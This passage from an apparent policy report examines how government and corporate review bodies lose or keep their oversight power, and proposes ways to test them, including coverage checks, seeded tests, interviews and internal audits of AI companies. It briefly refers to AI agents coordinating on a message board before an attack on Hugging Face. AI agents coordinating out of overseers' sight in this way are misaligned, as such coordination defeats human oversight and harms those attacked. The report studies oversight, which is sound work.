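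*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025) records that the appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled 6–3 that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss the commissioners. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution lets a president remove his subordinates at will. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes the one possible exception he left, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

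The argument for presidential control has some force. Voters can remove a president but not board members, so if no elected official can dismiss those members, nobody answers to the public when they use government power badly. The argument is weaker for the privacy board, which only examines and reports. A president can ignore its advice, so dismissing its members mainly gives him control over what they tell Congress and the public.

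LeBlanc and Felten could try to use Roberts's exception, but the statute still doesn't address removal. At a hearing in November 2026, their lawyer said Congress showed it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's executive office and deleting an important clause from the law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The judges were also considering removals from a second small board at the time (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

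If both could return while Williams was still serving, the board would have three members, just enough to open projects again. But by the time of the hearing, it had been unable to open projects for 22 months, about as long as the Intelligence Oversight Board had no members under George W. Bush.

### Inspectors general removed without notice

Inspectors general can audit which AI systems a department uses and whether its officials follow their own rules. On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed 17 inspectors general in identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". Only two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general kept their jobs, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*.

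The Inspector General Act lets a president dismiss inspectors general, but he must first give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. Trump gave neither when he dismissed 17 of them. Eight sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" he had broken the law.

Reyes still refused to reinstate them. The president could have sent the notice, waited 30 days and dismissed them lawfully, so they had lost only 30 days of work. She did not consider that irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She put the rest of the case, including a claim for back pay, on hold.

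The ruling is reasonable about what the eight officials were owed, but it leaves the notice rule with very little force. The 30 days give members of Congress time to ask whether a president is dismissing an inspector because of an investigation. A president who gives no notice now risks a critical judgment months later and perhaps an award of back pay.

The offices stayed open and kept their auditors and investigators, with acting or newly appointed heads in charge. Many audits also don't threaten anyone powerful enough to stop them. This makes the damage hard to measure. If a new inspector general drops a sensitive inquiry, or never starts one, there is no report to compare with what a predecessor might have written.

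### An inquiry with no investigators

The Cyber Safety Review Board brought together officials and private experts to investigate major computer break-ins, much as accident investigators study plane crashes. It had shown that it could criticise a powerful company. In an earlier inquiry, it found that a break-in to government accounts through Microsoft's systems was preventable and faulted the company's security culture, as Lawfare noted.

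In January 2025 the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) was investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to China who had broken into the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB. The department's acting secretary wrote that it was committed to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

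The department removed all the members of its advisory committees at once and invited them to reapply. Although a new administration may reasonably find that a department has too many advisory committees, the department did not distinguish a dormant panel from one that was in the middle of investigating foreign hackers.

A dismissed member told Axios that the Salt Typhoon review was still at an early stage, so the department didn't suppress a finished report (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Part of what was lost was the board's way of investigating, which had taken a few years to settle. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to have to start almost from scratch.

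The administration dismissed the CSRB's members, which Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* described as disbanding the board. Lawfare observed some time later that the administration had appointed nobody new but had left in place the executive order that established the board, although it had repealed other orders on cybersecurity. The board therefore still has a legal basis, and the president could revive it by naming members. Until then, the government has no standing panel of this kind to study an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

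### Two Pentagon boards become one

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, combined two advisory boards into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which does meet. One of the two, the Defense Innovation Board, had drafted the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. The other, the Defense Science Board, advised on weapons and technology more broadly.

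The new board's stated purpose was to give faster scientific assessments and get new equipment to soldiers sooner (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members*). The two boards it replaced overlapped, and a single board could save officials from answering the same questions twice. By June 2026 the new board had 33 members. Its first tasks concerned a missile test site in the Pacific and the delivery of software across the department.

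The two older boards no longer exist, but outside advice on military technology continues. It is less certain that anyone on the new board is responsible for asking whether a use of AI is acceptable. Neither old board could block a project, which limits what was lost in the merger. However, the 2020 principles show what an advisory board can achieve when asked about ethics, and the new board's opening agenda is mostly about speed.

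### Committees made for AI

Most federal agencies have an official in charge of AI, and the large ones should also have a committee. These arrangements come from two memoranda by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office.

The first, M-24-10, came out in March 2024 under President Biden. It required agencies to name a chief AI officer, and required the two dozen largest to set up an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official would lead each board, which had to meet at least twice a year. Agencies also had to list their uses of AI every year and apply minimum safeguards to those that could affect people's safety or rights.

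Trump's budget office replaced the previous memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which puts more weight on adopting AI quickly but keeps much of the earlier policy. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and governance boards, and still had to list the AI they used. The new memorandum merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies a year to apply safeguards such as testing before use, a written impact assessment and human oversight. Agencies must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements unless an exception applies.

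Under one of those exceptions, the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if the safeguard would increase risk overall or interfere with critical work, and must tell the budget office. Limited pilot projects can also be exempt. Both exceptions are sensible, but the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. If superiors judge the officer by how much AI the agency adopts, the officer has a reason to find that a safeguard interferes with critical work.

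Auditors have found the clearest problems in agencies' inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, and that 15 of the 20 had inventories with incomplete or inaccurate data. Two months later the GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, one of which wasn't AI. The department had a process for reviewing entries, but it didn't include confirming that a system was AI.

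Both audits show what information the governance boards had to start from, which matters because a board can't examine a system that nobody has listed. The audits came before the boards were required, so they aren't evidence that the boards failed.

Agencies' lists of AI uses have also grown quickly. In July 2025 the GAO reported that 11 agencies had declared 1,110 uses for 2024, or about 100 each on average, up from 571 the year before. Only some of these would need close attention, but a board of senior officials that met twice a year would have about 50 uses to review per meeting and would have to leave nearly all of the judging to staff.

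A different kind of audit would be needed to show whether the meetings change what agencies do. It would need to compare minutes and waiver decisions with each agency's later actions. An agency's inventory can be perfect even if its governance board only receives it. For now, these boards belong with the bodies that may well meet regularly but whose effect isn't visible from outside, since some may have persuaded a department to drop a bad system before anyone announced it.

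### Reviews of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, senior officials must review certain of these weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The reviewers at both stages include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they check that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

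As written, this procedure is strong because the first review takes place before the department has spent most of the money, and the reviewers are senior enough to refuse approval. But the directive exempts some types of weapon, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to publish how many weapons have gone through the review, how many failed, or how often the deputy secretary has waived it. In December 2024 Congress ordered the department to report to the congressional defence committees on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, so some legislators may know, but the public has only the directive's text. Even a published count of zero reviews would be ambiguous, because it could mean that no project had come far enough to need one or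 that project managers were describing their weapons as exempt types.

### A British committee that published its papers

In England, the West Midlands police have an ethics committee that examines data projects and publishes its papers. Its members are outside experts and local people who advise the chief constable and the elected commissioner but can't veto a project.

One project the committee examined was a tool for predicting who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers originally claimed it was up to 75 per cent accurate. In 2020 they found a mistake in how they had defined the training data, and correcting it reduced accuracy to below 20 per cent. The committee unanimously rejected the proposal to continue with the tool in that form, and the police did not deploy it.

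The developers, not the committee, found the mistake, and the police probably would not have defended such a tool for long. But the committee heard about the matter before officers were using the tool, understood what the numbers meant, and gave advice that the force followed. Outsiders can check all this in documents written at the time. A local police force has fewer secrets to protect than an army. Predictions about named individuals are sensitive too, but the committee discussed the tool without naming anyone.

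### What classification hides

The two budget office memoranda don't apply to AI in national security systems, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories of individual uses. The uses with the gravest consequences are therefore largely missing from the public lists. Secret inventories and reviews may exist and may be thorough, but outsiders can't tell.

The same problem limits what outsiders can say about the privacy board. Nextgov credited its members with a large part in exposing misuse of Section 702, because they could read the classified records. The staff now report that the FBI complies with its rules 98.5 per cent of the time, but the public can't check that figure. Before 2025, members from the other party could read the same files and publish a dissent. Removing them took away one of the few ways outsiders could judge a finding based on secret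 evidence.

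## How can one tell that a body has stopped working?

The quickest way to check whether a review body still works is to count its members and ask for the minutes of its last few meetings. This reveals empty seats and committees that never meet, but not a committee that meets every month without seeing the important decisions. Identifying those decisions requires a list from another source. Testing whether members would notice a dangerous proposal may require sending them one. The more searching methods cost more and need more help from the organisation, so most outsiders use only the first few.

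### Asking for the minutes

A record check covers a body's members, quorum, meeting dates and minutes. If the organisation publishes all four, the check takes an afternoon.

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a group opposed to biological weapons, asked 390 American biosafety committees for their minutes, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). Universities and companies need such a committee if they alter the DNA of organisms and receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's funder of medical research. NIH's guidelines require the committees to give their minutes to anyone who asks.

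Hammond faxed each committee a request for the minutes of its last two meetings. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) reported that 82 per cent of public universities and 79 per cent of private ones eventually replied, but only 45 per cent of biotechnology companies did. Many of the replies were weak evidence that a committee was working, since only two-thirds of the public universities and 57 per cent of the private ones produced minutes that recorded a review of any research.

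| Institution | What it sent | What lay behind the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tulane University | No minutes | Members had worked by telephone and email until 2004 |
| Rockefeller University | One set of minutes for four and a half years | The university said the committee had reviewed 161 research plans in that time, and that its electronic records weren't public |
| Medical College of Wisconsin | A pile of approval letters | The college said its committee had reviewed 222 plans |
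| Emory University | Minutes of three meetings, with no reviews in them | Some members had reviewed plans outside formal meetings |
| University of Hawaii at Manoa | Minutes of two meetings | The biosafety officer had written them from memory for Hammond |
| Utah State University | Minutes of one meeting and a list of approved projects | The meeting was the committee's first, and members called it after Hammond's request |

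The information on Utah State's first meeting comes from *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007), which Hammond submitted to Congress. He added that the university credited the committee with at least 48 approvals from before the committee existed.

A missing record may mean that nobody met, that members worked by email, or that the institution has minutes and won't share them. The Medical College of Georgia had left its reviews out of the minutes to keep researchers anonymous, and later solved this by using numbers instead of names. Several universities said they had misunderstood NIH's guidelines, and an NIH official conceded to Field that the system relied largely on trust.

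Hammond was also a campaigner who wanted tighter controls. His group rated fewer than 5 per cent of 439 committees "adequate", according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. The rating measured how open the committees were to the public, not how safe their laboratories were.

NIH had missed all this because the records it collected showed only whether a committee had members. Each year the committees sent it a list of members and their résumés, but no minutes. Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency still didn't audit committees, because it didn't see that as a funder's role.

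The requests themselves did some good. Hammond filed his first complaint on 3 May 2004, and eleven days later NIH sent every committee guidance on taking minutes and showing them to the public (Patterson (2004), in *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*). Tulane and Rockefeller said their committees began to meet in person after NIH's guidance that spring.

When Undark repeated the experiment with eight institutions around New York, none had supplied minutes after six weeks. Four, including Rockefeller, eventually did and invited the reporters to a meeting. The reporters watched three meetings and found brisk discussion. At Columbia University, a community member asked whether a laboratory could keep two dangerous coronaviruses from mixing. An observer learns more from watching a meeting than from reading minutes, although members may prepare better when they expect a journalist.

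A body that has stopped working can easily pass a check of its records, because it writes them itself. In July 2006, the biotechnology company AlphaVax filed a memo stating that its committee had "met and reviewed" a change to a research plan. According to Hammond, the company conceded that the committee hadn't met for more than three years.

A body can also leave the register. In November 2006 Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private committees that had refused to send minutes. Eight then supplied some, but 17 companies took their committees off NIH's register. Counting only the committees still registered would put the share that supplied minutes at 35 per cent (8 of 23) rather than 20 per cent (8 of 40).

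Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions to post the minutes of new meetings online, and NIH publishes the members' names, so checking the records takes very little effort. But the minutes cover only the research that someone brought to the committee.

### Comparing the docket with another list

A coverage check compares the docket with a list that somebody else keeps.

Hammond ran one after a second survey, which the Sunshine Project (2006) announced that March. He asked for three years of minutes and picked out 100 institutions with laboratories secure enough for dangerous germs. He searched public databases for federal grants that seemed to need such a laboratory, then checked the minutes for a review of each grant.

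| Relevant grants that the minutes showed as reviewed | Institutions |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| At least half, but not all | 11 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 28 |
| None | 27 |
| No relevant grants found | 32 |

Hammond told Congress that he could verify full oversight at only 2 per cent of the institutions. That figure includes 32 institutions that had no relevant grants and should be excluded. Of the other 68, 2 (3 per cent) had a recorded review of every grant, and 27 (40 per cent) had no recorded review of any.

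Some of the missing reviews probably did take place. At 73 per cent of the institutions, the minutes didn't routinely name the organism, so nobody could match a grant for plague research to an approval of a numbered project. NIH didn't issue more detailed guidance on what minutes should contain until February 2007 (Patterson (2007), in *Guidance on the Content of Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*), after the committees had written most or all of these minutes. Hammond also found minutes about work on anthrax and plague that matched no federal grant, so the list of grants was incomplete too.

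#### Estimating what neither list contains

Ecologists can estimate the size of a population from two incomplete lists. For the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose an AI company's computing records show 60 models that its review board should have seen. The board's docket lists 40 models, and 30 models appear in both places. The board therefore saw half of the models in the computing records (30 of 60). If it also saw half of all the models that required review, the 40 on its docket are half of the total, which must be about 80:

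total ≈ (60 × 40) ÷ 30 = 80

Coverage is 40 out of 80, or 50 per cent. The two lists together contain 70 different models (60 + 40 − 30), so about ten models appear on neither.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a model in the computing records is as likely as any other to be on the docket. Secret projects break this assumption, because a team that keeps its model from the board may also book its computing time under a vague name or use a partner's servers. Suppose the company has 20 such models in addition to the 80. The true total is then 100 and the true coverage 40 per cent, but the counts of 60, 40 and 30 stay the same, so the estimate is still 50 per cent. The method therefore overestimates the board's coverage when secret projects are missing from both lists.

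Code names cause the opposite error. If five of the 30 shared models have different names on the two lists, the checker will find only 25 matches. The estimated total then rises to 96 and coverage falls to 42 per cent, which understates the board's coverage. The checker should therefore compare dates, sizes and staff as well as names before anyone accuses a team of bypassing the board.

A third list helps, especially one that a secretive team doesn't control, such as electricity records, supplier invoices or the security department's register of compartments. If the board saw half the models in the computing records but only a tenth of those developed inside compartments, secrecy is a likely reason for the difference.

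#### Redefining what needs review

Managers can improve coverage on paper by deciding that fewer things need review. After Hammond complained about the Institute for Genomic Research, which later became part of the Venter Institute, the institute admitted that nine projects had missed their review. It said that another 116 genetic engineering projects didn't need one. Hammond found no sign in the correspondence that NIH had checked this claim before closing the case. The number of missed reviews depended mostly on whether the institute had classified the 116 disputed projects correctly. A coverage check should therefore include a sample of the cases that staff marked as exempt.

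Teams can also keep a project just below the threshold for review. Suppose a board must review every AI agent released to 1,000 or more colleagues. If twelve teams plan to release their agents to 900 to 999 people, and only two plan for 1,000 to 1,099, some of the twelve are probably avoiding review.

### Comparing dates

As with Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, a docket can list a review that came too late, so the checker also needs dates.

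*Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews* (Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen, 2016) used dates to check whether committees at about 75 US Department of Veterans Affairs research facilities did their reviews on time. The committees had to review every animal experiment again at intervals. The share of these reviews that lapsed fell from 5.6 per cent in 2011 to 2.7 per cent in 2015.

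Tsan and colleagues also found that researchers carried on with an experiment after its approval had lapsed in 47.2 per cent of lapses in 2012 and 7.4 per cent in 2015. This figure is more useful than the lapse rate for judging a committee's authority, because it shows whether researchers stop when their approval lapses. The department had begun to collect these figures in 2011, and the added attention may have caused some of the improvement. Staff may also have learned to keep tidier records.

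Dates can also show how long reviewers spent on each case. In 1996, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that some medical ethics boards spent one or two minutes on a review (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). A short discussion may be enough if members have read the papers beforehand. But the research plans submitted to Virginia Tech's biosafety committee were 50 to 100 pages long, according to Undark, and few people could read several of those the night before a meeting.

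Staff can backdate a form, so automatic records are safer evidence. A server log shows when the first user opened a model, even if the minutes give a different date. Managers can also make the real decision long before the review and schedule the formal one after it. If a company has already announced a launch date and signed up customers, a review in the week before launch is late. The checker should look for the date when the launch became difficult to cancel.

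### What a run of approvals can show

Outsiders often judge a review body by how often it refuses. A run of approvals is some evidence that the body approves proposals without scrutinizing them, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a board has approved 20 proposals in a row. A working board that refuses 10 per cent of proposals would produce such a run about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), while a board that approves everything would always produce one. The run is therefore about 8 times as likely with a board that approves everything as with a working board (1 ÷ 0.12).

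The odds that the board is a rubber stamp depend on both this 8 to 1 ratio and how common rubber stamps are among such boards. If one such board in five is a rubber stamp, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the run of approvals raises them to about 2 to 1. The result also depends on the guess that a good board refuses 10 per cent of proposals. If it refuses only 2 per cent, it would approve 20 in a row about two-thirds of the time, and the ratio would fall from 8 to 1 to only 1.5 to 1.

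Another calculation avoids guessing how often a good board refuses. It finds the highest refusal rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of no refusals in 20 cases:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14

The board has given twenty approvals and no refusals, but its true refusal rate could still be anything up to 14 per cent, or about one in seven, at 95 per cent confidence. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has testified to two formal requests for delay, but nobody can work out a rate without knowing how many models the committee reviewed.

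#### The surveillance court's approval rate

Both calculations treat the set of submitted proposals as fixed, but applicants may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the vote. Suppose engineers draft 25 launch plans, five of them unsafe. After hearing the board's early questions, they drop three of the unsafe plans and fix the other two. The board then approves all 22 plans that reach a vote, so its refusal rate is zero even though its review led engineers to drop or fix every unsafe plan.

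Critics called the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99 per cent of the government's applications. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in letters to leading senators in 2013 that the statistics covered only final applications, after the court's staff had questioned the drafts and the government had changed or withdrawn some of them. He wrote that over three months that year, the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about a quarter of the matters submitted.

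Walton's figure is better evidence than the approval rate, because it measures how often the court's review changed applications. But judges can question only what the government tells them. The same court had renewed the telephone records programme about ten times on the basis of a false description, and a high rate of changes wouldn't have revealed that.

Researchers have had a similar argument about the committees that review animal experiments. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a study of the minutes of 3,607 meetings that Swedish committees held between 1989 and 2000. The committees approved the great majority of applications, 18.1 per cent of them only after changes. Most of the requested changes came under "refinement", which means making an experiment less painful or distressing for the animals. Some researchers took the high approval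 rate as a sign that the committees worked badly. Others answered that no standard exists for how many proposals a committee ought to reject.

The critics would have a stronger case if they could point to approved proposals that the committees should have refused. Refusals are also easy to manufacture, since managers who want a committee to look strict can have staff submit a few hopeless proposals for it to turn down.

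### Tracing what changed

Software teams usually keep old versions of their work, so a checker can compare the product users received with a draft made before anyone prepared for the review. For each important difference, the checker asks who wanted the change and whether the team would have made it without the review.

Engineers make some changes because they expect a strict review, and no document will record that reason. Comparing projects just above and just below the threshold for review can help reveal this effect. If agents released to slightly more than 1,000 colleagues have much better logs than agents released to slightly fewer, the prospect of a review may be improving the logs. The comparison fails if teams limit their releases to avoid the board, because the most careless teams will then cluster just below the threshold.

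Checking whether the organisation obeys the body is easier. The checker picks ten safeguards that the body ordered and looks for each one in the running system. If all ten are there, up to 26 per cent of the body's orders could still be unfulfilled, by the formula used for refusals. But one missing safeguard would show that the organisation had not fully obeyed. A good sample includes old orders, because a team may install a safeguard for a launch and remove it six months later.

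A second panel can also review approved cases again. NIH once made Virginia Tech's biosafety committee re-review all the relevant research on campus, after finding that the committee wasn't working properly. Zach Adelman, who later chaired it, told Undark that researchers had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". Counting the new conditions that came out of the re-review would have measured how much the earlier reviews had missed.

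Reviewers who know that someone is counting the changes they request may request trivial ones to raise the count. The checker should therefore judge how much each change reduced the danger, because a corrected spelling mistake and a new limit on what an agent can reach would each count as one change.

### Planting a case

In a seeded test, someone gives reviewers a planted case with a known correct answer. This tests their skill directly, without waiting for a real danger.

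Between January 2008 and March 2009, the GAO ran such a test on American medical ethics boards, which must approve experiments on people before they begin. Its investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a company whose only premises were a mailbox. The device matched several official examples of a "significant risk" product. The plan for testing it on patients was vague about important details and mentioned animal studies that had never taken place.

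The investigators sent the plan to three commercial boards. They chose boards with relatively light paperwork.

| | Board 1 | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asked for | Simpler language in the consent form | The results of the animal studies | The diagram for recording incisions, and details of times and places |
| Its opinion of the plan | "Probably very safe" | "Awful" and "junk" | The "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", in one member's words |
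| Result | Approved unanimously | Not approved | Rejected unanimously |
| Did it question the forged licence? | No | No | No |

The board that approved the plan accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device. A search of the agency's public database would have turned up no clearance. According to Kutz, who led the investigation, the board had also approved trials for major drug companies and advertised a "triple check" for quality. It had members, kept minutes and voted unanimously, so it would have passed a check of its records.

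ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the tested board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company, which admitted that it had wrongly relied on its members' professional credentials. The test led Coast to announce in April 2009 that it would close once other boards had taken over its trials (Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*).

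The GAO also invented an ethics board. It registered the board online with the Department of Health and Human Services, which listed it in a public directory. The GAO advertised the board with the words "Fast Approval!", and a real company then sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The department also approved the fake device company's written promise to follow the ethics rules, even though the promise named the fake board as the company's reviewer.

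Department officials said they didn't check whether such filings were true. Three employees handled about 600 a month. The officials expected to catch any fraud later, when a company applied for money. But one of the boards that had rejected the device said the company's official number had made it look credible. So a listing in a directory doesn't prove that a review body exists or works.

#### What the test left open

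Congress had asked whether a dangerous plan could get past an ethics board, and the GAO's test shows that it could. One of the three boards approved it, but three is too few to estimate how many others would have. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, the true share could lie anywhere between about 1 and 91 per cent. It picked boards with little paperwork, which may have been laxer than most. The investigators also worked only by email and fax, and Kutz acknowledged that a telephone call or a visit would have exposed them.

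A seeded test is much more informative about a single body if it includes a few more cases. Reviewers who miss half of all serious faults have a 3 per cent chance of catching all five planted faults (0.5⁵). Catching all five is therefore good evidence that reviewers miss fewer than half, at least for faults of the same kind.

An AI company's internal auditors could send the review board a launch plan for an agent whose logs have suspicious gaps. That would test whether members notice the gaps, but not whether a real warning would reach them. To test that, the auditors would have to plant the gaps in the results that an ordinary tester sees, and see whether a warning reaches the board. Someone with the power to stop the launch must know about the test, in case nobody else acts.

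Seeded tests take reviewers' time, and people who discover that a colleague tricked them may trust the next warning less. Managers can spoil a test by tipping off the reviewers or choosing easy faults. Reviewers may also watch for the kind of fault they missed last time and overlook others. So auditors should vary the cases, keep the timing secret, and report the results to the board of directors rather than to the managers.

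### Asking staff in confidence

Employees can describe things that are never written down. An engineer may know that her team labeled a rollout an experiment to avoid a review, or that a reviewer withdrew an objection after a call from a senior manager.

Specific interview questions work better than general ones. "Does the safety board do a good job?" is likely to get a polite answer. The answer to "When did you last change a plan because of the board?" is an event the interviewer can check. The answer to "Which project should have gone to the board and didn't?" may be a project to add to the coverage check.

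People sometimes admit failures when asked. According to Undark, researchers surveyed hundreds of biosafety committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010, and many that answered acknowledged practices that broke NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to ensure that the relevant experiments were reviewed, which minutes would not have revealed.

Interviews are least reliable where an organisation compartmentalises information, because most employees don't know what happens in other compartments. Suppose five of a company's 200 researchers know about a bypass. An interviewer who talks to 30 of the 200, chosen at random, has only a 56 per cent chance of meeting any of the five. Interviewers would do better to choose people by their jobs, starting with those who work across compartments, such as security staff, accountants and the engineers who run the servers.

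Fear also keeps people quiet. Adelman had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short while he was still seeking tenure, which required senior colleagues' approval. An employee in that position won't speak frankly if the manager can work out who talked. When Undark's reporter observed a committee meeting at NYU Langone Health, it was held entirely online, but the hospital made the reporter watch from a conference room with a press officer, an administrator and someone from the legal department. Such supervision may be tolerable at a public meeting, but it would keep people from speaking frankly in a confidential interview.

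Some witnesses have a grievance, and others want to protect a company whose shares they own, so an interviewer should treat an accusation as a lead and look for a document that would confirm it, such as a calendar entry, a draft or a server log. Agreement among witnesses is stronger evidence when they work in different units and haven't compared notes.

### Which method tests which condition

In this table, "yes" means a method can test a condition directly, and "partly" means it gives only indirect evidence. An embedded evaluator could run most of the methods, depending on what access the company allows.

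| Method | Members and quorum | Learns in time | Staff and skill | Can change or stop a decision | Decisions carried out | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record check | Yes | No | No | No | No | Anyone, if the records are public; otherwise a regulator or court |
| Coverage check | No | Yes | No | No | No | Internal auditors, a regulator or an embedded evaluator |
| Comparison of dates | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Anyone with both sets of dates |
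| Refusal rate | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Anyone with a full count of decisions |
| Tracing of changes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internal auditors or an embedded evaluator with access to drafts and running systems |
| Seeded test | Partly | Yes, if planted early enough | Yes | Partly | Partly | Internal auditors who report to the board of directors, or a government auditor |
| Confidential interviews | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | A regulator, an inspector general or an outside investigator |

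## What keeps a review body working?

Internal auditors, legal duties, staff channels and outside evaluators can help keep a review body working. They mostly help the body learn of matters in time, which is the second condition for oversight. Auditors can also check that managers carry out the body's decisions, and evaluators can supply skills that its members lack. None of the four gives a body the power to stop a decision. That power has to come from the rules that set the body up, or from an agreement like the one that lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) halt a release.

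### Auditors who report to the board

Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should copy an arrangement that most listed companies already use. Product teams own the risks of what they build. Specialists in areas like security and compliance help those teams and challenge them. Internal auditors stay out of the daily work and tell the board whether everyone else is managing risk properly. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the staff who test models for it would count as specialists, so auditors would check their work as well as the engineers'.

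Internal auditors' independence depends on reporting to the board rather than to managers, which the safety director at NASA's Marshall center could not do. But Schuett warned that senior managers can still capture auditors, because managers decide how helpful their staff will be and an auditor may want a job in management.

At OpenAI, it would matter which directors the auditors reported to. Most of the people who govern the for-profit company want its products to sell, as they should. If the auditors reported to the SSC instead, the committee would gain its own staff, which it isn't publicly known to have.

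#### What they would check

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which auditors could work. They could test a model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls and logs), or the way the company makes decisions, including its safety committees, release approvals and the rules for overriding them. For SAG, auditors could measure coverage and check that the safeguards it asked for are still running. They could also pick several incidents, such as the alert of 27 June before the Hugging Face attack, and trace who heard about each one and when. Finally, they could list the times leadership rejected SAG's advice and check whether the SSC learned of each.

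These checks mostly concern whether a review body learns of matters in time and whether its decisions are carried out (the second and fifth conditions). Auditors could also report that a committee lacked a quorum or a security expert, but someone else would have to appoint the missing members.

Gomez and colleagues rated audits of decision-making as the cheapest of the three kinds and the least disruptive to launches. The findings of these audits also stay valid longest, since a company changes its committees less often than its models. But such an audit doesn't directly test anything technical. A committee could follow every rule while relying on a test that fails to detect a dangerous ability, and an auditor who read only its minutes would find nothing wrong. Gomez and colleagues therefore saw advantages in combining the kinds of audit, although this costs the most.

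#### Independence, expertise and secrecy

An outside firm depends less on the company's managers than an in-house team does, but hiring one means sharing secrets with another organisation. An in-house team avoids that risk but may find it harder to criticise colleagues. There are also few people who can judge whether a test of a frontier model is sound, and AI companies want to hire most of them for other work. Gomez and colleagues favoured a mixture, in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. Specialists could read the most sensitive material in a closed room, or for a limited time.

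Secrecy is a weaker objection to auditing review bodies than to auditing models. To measure SAG's coverage, an auditor needs SAG's docket and the names, dates and sizes of training runs and internal deployments. Competitors would value this information, but they couldn't use it to rebuild a model.

Audits also have to be frequent enough. AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so a company could release three between one annual audit and the next. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board 46 days before the Hugging Face attack began. An annual audit of that network, held on a random day of the year, would have had a 13 per cent chance of falling within those 46 days (46 ÷ 365). A quarterly audit would have had about a 50 per cent chance (46 ÷ 91). More frequent audits take up more of the engineers'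 time, which Schuett also listed among the main drawbacks.

#### Does it work, and does anyone have it?

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies mostly cover ordinary companies and risks, and the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to hire good auditors. Credit Suisse had a large internal audit department when its Counterparty Oversight Committee failed to deal with Archegos. Auditors who work from an annual plan may never review the committee that matters that year.

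No AI developer is publicly known to have internal auditors who examine its safety committees. Microsoft has internal auditors, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether they examine AI risks. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that internal or external checks at any frontier developer covered company-wide governance or whether the company followed its own safety framework. The internal teams promised in the White House Accord don't fill this gap, because they would also repair the controls they check.

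### Directors' duty to keep themselves informed

Delaware law gives directors a personal reason to find out what their company is doing. It applies to Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company because both are Delaware corporations.

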